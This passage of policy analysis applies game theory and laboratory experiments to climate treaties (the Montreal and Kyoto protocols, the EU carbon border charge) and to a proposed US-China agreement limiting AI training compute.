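Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that such a promise would not be credible. Countries refrain from tariffs because they expect the same in return, so a country that faces new tariffs has good reason to retaliate. If outsiders retaliate in the ten-country example, and each restriction also lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, a country gains by joining only if more than seven others have joined, up from five. With weaker trade measures, joining might never be worthwhile.

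Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory with groups of five students. Each student chose whether to contribute to a public good, and contributing cost the student more than it returned to them. Groups could keep trade separate from this choice or link the two. If they linked them, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. In the linked game, a student earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four also contributed when the gains from trade were large, but only if all four did when the gains were small.

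In some groups, a single player could impose the link on everyone. In others, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Twenty groups played each combination.

| | One player can impose the link | Link needs enough committed players |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gains from trade** | 19 groups tried it, 15 coordinated very well | 19 tried it, almost all coordinated very well |
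| **Small gains from trade** | 20 tried it, fewer than half succeeded | 15 tried it and succeeded |

When one player could impose the link, groups were quicker to try it but failed more often, and they earned less overall than under the voting rule. An experiment with students playing for a few euros is weak evidence of how governments would act in a trade war, but the result supports the theoretical case for getting enough countries to commit before imposing any penalties.

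### Europe's border charge as a partial test

The European Union launched its carbon border charge in 2023 without waiting for enough countries to commit, and began phasing it in fully in 2026. The charge applies to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, it is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones when they sell in the EU.

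The European charge depends on the emissions from making particular goods, whereas the tariff Nordhaus proposed would apply to everything a non-member exports. Nordhaus thought charges like the European one would do little to get countries to join a climate agreement, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. For example, the United States exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on electricity imports would put almost no pressure on its coal-fired power stations.

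Other countries have objected strongly. In the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), Alfonso Medinilla reports that India and South Africa have repeatedly complained that the EU is acting unilaterally. The dispute arose again at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. The same two countries were the most reluctant to join in Nordhaus's model. South Africa joined his club in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff and India in 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Canada.

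Medinilla also thinks some exporters could benefit. A country with cheap renewable electricity might attract investment in low-carbon steel or aluminium and gain an advantage in the European market. That would give its industry a reason to become cleaner, though it would not necessarily give its government a reason to accept a limit on the country's total emissions.

Even after the objections, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to strengthen the charge. It will cover 417 more goods further down the supply chain from January 2028, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026). So a large market can impose a climate-related trade measure and keep it despite complaints. It is still unknown whether such a measure can bring countries into a treaty, because the EU has not offered them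 one to join.

### A chip treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed AI proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

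The agreement would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some systems had already exceeded that limit by 2025, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing systems. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

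The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without anyone's approval.

Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then economic sanctions if necessary. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt its work.

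Access to chips, if only members get it, works as an incentive from the start, whereas a tariff in the ten-country game works only once enough countries impose it. A country will join if access is worth more than 2.5 to it, no matter how few others have joined. Withholding chips also makes an outsider less able to cause the harm, which a tariff on a polluter cannot do.

All this requires the coalition to control the supply of chips. It could plausibly do so for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips and would have nowhere else to buy them if the United States and China both refused to sell. Scher and colleagues think the two leaders would have some time to bring in the others. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, but that the next country would probably need a couple of years if both paused.

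Chips are much less useful for getting the two leaders to agree. The United States already restricts what China can buy, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to lift the restrictions, but more chips would also make it easier for China to break the agreement later. China's dependence on foreign chips may not last. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output suggest that the United States is still well ahead, but it would lose this leverage if Chinese production caught up. China has no comparable control over American chip supplies.

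The two countries would therefore need some other reason to sign. Scher and colleagues expect that reason to be fear of extinction. They wrote that neither government was worried enough as of mid-2025, but leaders would act if they understood the danger. They also acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, which Aschenbrenner and Anthropic most want to preserve.

In Barrett's model, cooperation is easier to sustain between two countries than among ten. Two patient countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can always sustain full cooperation, because each has good reason to punish the other for defecting. The threat to abandon a treaty if one country stays out could also be more credible for AI than for climate. Nine countries would keep a climate treaty going without the tenth, but they would not keep an AI limit if the tenth could use their restraint to dominate them.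 A capable country that openly refused to join could therefore expect the others to race it rather than let it free-ride.

Barrett's model assumes that all countries can see what the others do. Under that assumption, a threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But if a country could join, receive chips and secretly build a superintelligence, the rewards for membership would help it cheat. The proposal therefore relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find such projects in time.

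### Thresholds and the price of leaving

Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, draws three lessons from climate policy for people working on AI safety. One is that governments should turn specific measures of what an AI system can do into legal conditions for releasing it. She thinks the Montreal Protocol worked partly because scientists gave governments specific, measurable indicators to act on. Tests that the evaluation organisation METR runs before AI systems are released could be a starting point, although she accepts that fast progress makes benchmarks hard to set.

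Scher and colleagues would consider testing before release too late, because a developer can misuse a dangerous system, or lose control of it, without releasing it. They also think nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so they would instead limit the number of calculations used in training. Such a limit is easier to define in a treaty, but the number of calculations is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and it gets rougher as training methods improve.

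Schwab's second lesson is that a treaty should penalize countries for leaving. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty, but an AI treaty could tie access to members' markets, or developers' legal liability, to continued membership. Barrett's theory supports this, since a penalty for leaving has the same effect as one for never joining. In the ten-country game, a penalty of more than 2.5 would keep every member in the treaty.

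The size of the penalty depends on whose markets the treaty covers. An AI company might accept safety rules to keep its European customers, just as a steelmaker might install cleaner furnaces. But if the United States left, its companies would still have their home market, and many foreign customers might have no equally good product to switch to. Lost sales would also matter little to a government that expected superintelligence to give it military dominance. A fixed penalty stops working when the reward for staying out is large enough, as in Nordhaus's club at $100 per ton.

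Schwab's last lesson concerns domestic politics. Climate groups have spent decades gaining trust and access to parliaments, and Schwab thinks AI campaigners would make faster progress by working through those channels than by building their own. That could help a government ratify a treaty, but it would not give any country a reason to join one that others were ignoring.

### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

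An "AI Paris Agreement" would apply pledge and review to AI without penalties, and countries would tighten their commitments over time. One country might limit the size of training runs, and another might require safety tests or let foreign experts inspect its laboratories.

Barrett's own arithmetic supports this approach. If demanding treaties attract few members, a flexible one could at least include both the United States and China from the start, since neither would have to accept a limit it had not chosen. Governments could also revise their commitments as the technology changed. A treaty with a fixed limit on computation would have to be renegotiated every few years, and each negotiation would give reluctant members a chance to weaken it.

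If the race is mainly a problem of trust, published commitments might be enough. In an earlier example, two countries raced even though both would have preferred to pause, because neither knew how the other judged the risk. A credible report from each side could have prevented that. But a country that intended to race could publish the same commitments, so the reports would have to include evidence that others could check.

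Flexible commitments would achieve much less in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with adjustable cuts, each country would pledge the 1 unit it was going to cut anyway. Barrett and his co-authors call the voluntary commitments made at climate conferences mostly "hollow" for this reason.

A flexible agreement could still be a first step towards a stricter one. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows, which is how they think arms control has usually developed. The risk is that governments would stop at the first stage, since they could do so without losing anything, while chips spread to more countries and the coalition lost its means of bringing in outsiders.

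## Does a shared catastrophe make people cooperate? Laboratory evidence

If the AI race is a stag hunt, people facing a common disaster should be able to hold back together without anyone forcing them to, provided they trust each other. Experimenters have tested this by giving people money and warning them that they may lose it unless their group gives up enough.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known game of this kind in 2008, as a model of climate change. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, all six kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each probability.

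| Risk of loss if the target is missed | Each student's payoff if all pay €20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the students did better on average by keeping their money, and at 50 per cent they had nothing to gain by paying. Only the 90 per cent version tests whether people can avoid a disaster that is clearly worth avoiding, and half the groups in that version narrowly failed.

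### Talking, treaties and extortion

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that those groups should have found the disaster easy to avoid. At a 90 per cent risk, a student whose five partners each pay €20 keeps €20 by doing the same, but can expect to keep only €4 by paying nothing. If nobody else pays, a student cannot reach the target alone and has no reason to try. This makes the game a stag hunt, which Barrett calls a coordination game. He thinks half the groups failed mainly because the students could not communicate.

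Later experiments support him. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a very similar game in which groups of six could propose a target and pledge contributions. Nine groups out of ten reached $120. The paper also describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which groups were much more likely to succeed when they could make pledges.

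Barrett also shows that a treaty could hold without penalties. Suppose all six players agree to pay €20 each and one then leaves. The other five can cut their payments to €16.80 each, so the fund is €36 short. The player who left might as well pay the €36, since it would then keep €4, the same as it could expect if the target were missed. It ends up with €4 instead of €20, while the others each keep €23.20. In the ten-country game, by contrast, a country that left a full treaty came out ahead.

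This works only if the five commit first. If the leaver could convince them that it would never contribute, they would do better to pay €24 each and keep €16 than to let the disaster happen, and the leaver would keep its whole €40.

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti found that some of 540 students, who could not communicate, paid less than their fair share throughout and left the others to make up the difference. It was usually in the others' interest to do so. When a group had too many such players, the rest could not cover the gap and everyone stood to lose. So people can free-ride on others' payments even when everyone wants to avoid the disaster.

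### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In these examples, the players know exactly how much they must pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this amount. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

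When the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than promised. Barrett and Dannenberg then kept the threshold at 150 but made the loss uncertain, from €10 to €20. All ten groups reached the threshold, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation.

Not knowing where the threshold lay had a much larger effect. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed only 77 on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of it. Making the size of the loss uncertain as well produced almost the same result.

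The reason is that a single chip can matter much more when the threshold is known. If the others have contributed 149 chips, the 150th saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip within that range lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 including the €0.05 return on every chip, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

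This reasoning also predicts how much uncertainty there can be before cooperation fails. An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the chip's net cost of €0.95. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) by adding three narrower ranges, again with ten groups each.

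| Threshold, in chips | Value to its buyer of a chip that lowers the risk | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (the 150th chip) | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
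| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. In the 145–155 game, six groups did not contribute enough to guarantee that they would avoid the catastrophe, but they still had some chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 game, no group contributed more than 139 chips, so every group was certain to suffer it.

Players behaved less selfishly than in the theory, which predicts no contributions in the last three rows. In the 100–200 game, the most common choice was to contribute all ten cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. This is much better than contributing nothing if each contribution does some good by itself, but it could not prevent the disaster.

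Players who knew the threshold mostly used pledges to tell the others what they were going to do. When the range was wide, players pledged more than they intended to give, hoping to encourage the others.

### Warnings

Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds as a disaster approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of this with 240 people, mostly in their twenties, at an Australian university. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the ten rounds, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

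| What the group knew | Average contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised contributions significantly. But with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning contributed the $132 needed to make them safe.

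The groups in the second row cooperated quite well under uncertainty, and better than the result suggests, though not enough to make themselves safe. With a range that wide, complete safety would have cost each player the whole $40. The best plan for the group was to contribute about $107 and accept a 56 per cent risk of disaster. Groups came close to that, although theory predicts that self-interested players would contribute only about $11.

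A smaller disaster that arrives first can also serve as a warning. Milinski and Innocenti ran three versions of the game, and in two of them, groups that fell behind schedule lost money along the way. In the harsher version, the losses rose from £1 each in round 2 to £16 each in round 8. Players paid more as these deadlines approached and less afterwards, and their groups reached the final target no more often than groups that faced no such losses. If governments behaved the same way, an AI accident might make them more careful for a while without leading to a lasting limit.

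### The danger point for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, or whether there is a single such point. In this respect, AI is closer to the bottom row of the chip table than to the top row.

Suppose two developers know that the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps in capability. One developer could gain 3 by taking the next step, and each would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The step carries a 1 per cent risk, so each developer's expected loss is 2. The first developer takes the step because it gains more than it expects to lose, even though the two together expect to lose 4. If they had narrowed the range to the next ten steps, the risk would have been 10 per cent and each developer's expected loss 20, so the first developer would not have taken the step.

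Measuring the danger more precisely could therefore help countries agree, as well as helping engineers. But a modest improvement might achieve little, since contributions in the chip experiments barely rose when the range shrank from 30 chips to 20.

The size of the catastrophe matters too. If it cost each developer 400, the first step would cost 4 on average, and the developer would hold back even with the wide range. In the chip game, a loss of €150 would in theory sustain cooperation up to a range of about 158 chips, well above the range of 100 at which the students failed to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg never raised the loss above €20, so their results do not show how people would respond to a danger many times larger than the cost of avoiding it. People who think AI could kill everybody can reasonably say that this is the case that matters.

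In these games, generous players can also make up for a selfish one, because only the group's total contribution counts. Extra caution at one AI company does much less to offset a rival's carelessness.

### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race directly by pairing people recruited online as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

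The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the higher this risk, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who always chose it. Losers faced no such risk.

If a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and each player makes the same choice throughout, these are a player's average payoffs:

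| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 per cent the game looks like a stag hunt, except that players could change course every round, and a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine carries only a 10 per cent risk and brings an average of 99 points instead of 59. Restraint can last only if the rival responds to an Unsafe choice by also playing Unsafe.

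The participants took a lot of risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. They did choose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent, a version the researchers added later.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This pattern came from an unplanned analysis, but it agrees with many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people also tend to copy their partners. It suggests that both early restraint and early recklessness could spread.

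The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more inclined to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, human participants had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and most varied much less from race to race than people did. In a separate test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. A government that used such models to predict a rival's behaviour could get very different predictions depending on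 which model it chose.

### From students to governments

In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies that used games to study climate cooperation, 67 of them with threshold games like Milinski's. They think threshold games represent treaty negotiations fairly well. But 92 of the studies used only students, and 21 recruited people from groups of particular interest, such as climate policymakers. About half of the games had fewer than 200 participants.

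They also found that 148 studies started with no existing level of cooperation, whereas governments negotiating over AI would start in the middle of a race. Only 17 let players communicate, although communication made a large difference in the threshold games. Most asked players to give money, but cutting emissions often means giving up something profitable, as slowing AI would. One study they cite found tentative signs that groups have more trouble reaching a target when players can also take from the common fund.

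The players in the main threshold experiments also had the same money and the same amount to lose, so the experiments did not test the situation in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leading country pauses and the one behind does not. The stakes were small, with Hurlstone's participants taking home about $20 on average. Each game lasted one decision or ten rounds, while a limit on AI might have to last for decades and survive several changes of government.

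For AI, the most important thing missing from the shared-catastrophe experiments is a prize for the player who defects. A student who holds back chips saves a few euros but gains no power over the other nine. The race experiment does have a prize, but a setback ruins only the winner, so the players do not share a catastrophe. In the example of the two developers, knowing the danger point to within ten steps was enough to stop them because the next step was worth only 3. If that step brought a military advantage worth 30, a developer would take it despite the average loss of 20.

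## Why did the ozone treaty succeed and Kyoto fall short?

Governments have negotiated two binding treaties to limit gases that do worldwide harm. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent within two decades. Many of the same governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol ten years later, but the United States never joined, Canada withdrew, and researchers disagree about whether the treaty reduced world emissions at all.

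### How the ozone treaty worked

The ozone treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts.

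In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research and work towards common rules, but did not require cuts in CFCs. That year, scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by 40 per cent since 1957. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and the talks sped up. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts that the United States proposed a cut of 95 per cent and the European Community only a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on halving CFCs by 1998.

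The treaty first froze consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1990). It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its own factories and buying CFCs from abroad.

The treaty would take effect only when at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, according to the copy in the legal database Qanoon. Countries met this requirement in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

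The original trade rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gave members one year to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members would later ban products containing the chemicals and consider banning goods made with them. They also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Members could exempt a country outside the treaty that proved it was meeting the limits, so a country could avoid the trade restrictions by cutting its CFCs without joining.

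The current version, also from the Ozone Secretariat, bans exports to outsiders as well. It treats a member as an outsider for any chemical whose limits that member has not accepted. So when members added a chemical to the treaty, any country that refused the limits risked losing its trade in that chemical.

Developing countries needed different terms. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years, and then gave them another ten to halve it. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay these countries' extra cost of compliance, and to give them access to substitute technology. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) calls this critical to getting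 more countries to sign. The fund had received $5 billion by November 2023. Donors and recipients have seven seats each on its committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

The members also tightened the limits over time. By 1990 they had replaced the plan to halve CFCs with one to eliminate them by 2000. The members review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report. When a country falls behind, a committee of ten members first offers help and more time.

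The latest major change is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chemicals companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The United States ratified the amendment in 2022 with votes from more than 20 Republican senators, so a binding limit on greenhouse gases can pass the Senate if it is narrow enough.

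Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2022 scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Setbacks have included illegal production of the banned chemical CFC-11 in China. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay the recovery by up to ten years.

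### What Kyoto required, and of whom

Kyoto gave each industrialised country an emissions target for 2008 to 2012, relative to 1990. The United States was to cut emissions by 7 per cent, Japan by 6 and the European Union by 8, while Norway, Iceland and Australia could increase theirs. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Countries that emitted less than their target could sell the difference to others.

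The targets varied greatly in difficulty, as Sunstein's figures for 2003 show. Germany's and Spain's targets differ so much because the EU had divided its joint target among its members.

| | Target for 2008–2012 | Change from 1990 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine** | 0% | −46% |
| **Russia** | 0% | −39% |
| **Germany** | −21% | −18% |
| **Sweden** | +4% | −2% |
| **Japan** | −6% | +13% |
| **United States** | −7% (never ratified) | +13% |
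| **Canada** | −6% | +24% |
| **Spain** | +15% | +42% |

Russia's emissions had already fallen to 70 per cent of their 1990 level by 1997, because its economy had shrunk. Its target of 100 per cent therefore required no cuts and gave it a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. Germany's emissions had also fallen, because East German industry had collapsed after reunification. Sunstein concludes that the United States would have borne by far the largest cost.

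Kyoto had no equivalent of the Montreal trade rules, so a country could miss its target, leave the treaty or never join, and still trade with the members as before. Its compliance process was meant to rely on fixed rules and neutral experts, but Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, finds that countries only partly put this into practice. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew in 2011. The United States had already rejected the treaty in 2001, after the Senate objected to the exemption for developing countries.

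### What Kyoto changed

In 2007 Sunstein expected most of the EU countries with targets to miss them. The final data, released in 2015, looked much better. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout had emitted more than their targets allowed. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped, and they covered it with credits from elsewhere, so all 36 countries complied.

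Michael Grubb, in *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*, cites this result in Kyoto's defence. But the countries did so well largely because many of the targets were easy. As a group they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus that countries such as Russia had from the start. They also estimate that the margin would have been 1 billion tonnes a year smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. With those two countries and without the hot air, the group would have missed its targets by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year, though either change alone would still have left a surplus.

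Compliance does not show how much difference a treaty made, because some countries would have met their targets anyway. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate what emissions would have been without Kyoto. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used countries without targets to make this estimate and found that the protocol had cut members' emissions by about 7 per cent. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied a related method to the largest emitters one at a time and found no significant effect in any of them. The two results may be compatible, because one country's emissions vary so much from year to year that a 7 per cent fall can be hard to distinguish from chance, while an average over many countries varies less.

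Emissions cut in one country can also reappear in another. If a steelworks closes in Germany and a Chinese one supplies its customers, German emissions fall but world emissions may not. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) therefore measures each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing what its people buy, wherever it is made.

Countries that accept targets may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions. To allow for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. Joining the court suggests that a country is willing to bind itself by treaty, but should not itself change emissions. Like Maamoun, they found that Kyoto cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But they also found that it left carbon footprints unchanged,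 and concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), a later study, examined trade directly and found that countries with targets imported about 8 per cent more embodied carbon (the emissions from producing the imported goods) from countries without targets. This is compatible with Maamoun's result, because a country that moves production abroad still reduces its emissions at home.

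The Montreal Protocol guarded against this problem by counting imported CFCs towards a country's limit and by banning members from buying CFCs, and many products containing them, from non-members. Kyoto counted only what a country emitted on its own territory and did not restrict trade.

### Neither treaty was a prisoner's dilemma for Washington

Sunstein uses prominent estimates from the time to compare what the two treaties were worth to the United States. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures draw on work by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars.

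| Billions of dollars, for the US | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, all members comply** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **Montreal, US complies alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Kyoto, all members comply** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| **Kyoto, US complies alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The EPA's figures showed that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country always loses by acting alone. The figures for Kyoto showed that the United States would lose even if every member complied, which would give it no reason to want the treaty. Sunstein concludes that neither treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for the United States.

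The EPA figures leave out the case in which every country except the United States cut CFCs, which is when free-riding is most tempting. But the United States would have gained from free-riding only if its own cuts added less than $21 billion to the benefit of everyone else's, about 1.5 per cent of what those cuts would have been worth if it had acted alone. A gain that small seems unlikely for a country that consumed about a third of the world's CFCs.

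The EPA's estimate, which counted skin cancers and cataracts as far ahead as 2165, may have been much too high. A rougher estimate that Sunstein takes from later work stops at 2060 and puts the worldwide net benefit at about $900 billion, less than the EPA expected for the United States acting alone. Even so, the EPA could have overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of 65 without changing the conclusion.

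The Kyoto estimate is more open to dispute. The cost ranges from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade allowances. The benefit was so small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. Sunstein argues that officials of both parties had a rough sense of the figures, and that this affected their decisions. He does not claim that the figures were right or that senators had studied them.

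The figures are also a poor guide to other climate treaties. Sunstein thinks climate change may well be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a treaty with limits for developing countries and worldwide emissions trading would benefit the world. If he is right, the American refusal to join Kyoto is weak evidence that countries cannot escape such a dilemma, because by these figures Kyoto did not offer the United States a way out.

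### Why others followed the United States

Few other countries had as strong a reason as the United States to act alone on ozone. European governments wanted only a freeze. Many developing countries expected less benefit, partly because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. Sunstein thinks many countries would have made large cuts only if others did too. The United States also needed other countries to make cuts. The EPA projected that if the United States acted alone, it would reduce ozone loss in 2050 from 16 per cent to about 10, but in 2100 only from 50 per cent to 49, because other countries' growing emissions would cancel almost all of the gain.

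In the ten-country game, one country that gains more than the others from restraint can change the outcome. Say holding back still costs each country 3.5, and nine of them still gain 1 for every country that holds back, including themselves, but the tenth gains 4. The tenth then holds back whatever the others do. Each of the nine would still lose 2.5 by joining it, but the tenth could pay them 3 each to do so. Each country it paid would end up 0.5 better off, and the tenth would gain 1 from each such deal.

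The ozone fund worked similarly. By the EPA's figures, other countries' cuts were worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, while all donors together had paid only $5 billion into the fund by 2023. At that price, a donor with a large stake in the ozone layer could pay for other countries' cuts out of self-interest.

### Design, substitutes and self-interest

In Project Syndicate, Barrett and his co-authors credit the trade rules for Montreal's success and say Kyoto "did not get the incentives right". Jehn adds in a 2026 blog post that once the main producing countries had signed, outsiders could barely obtain the chemicals. But since every country eventually joined, it is hard to separate the effect of the trade rules from the effects of the fund or cheaper substitutes.

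The same rules would have been hard to apply to Kyoto. Members of the ozone treaty could ban imports of CFCs and refrigerators without disrupting much other trade, but almost everything countries trade involves burning fossil fuel. On the figures above, trade restrictions would also have had to cost the United States at least $313 billion to make joining worthwhile.

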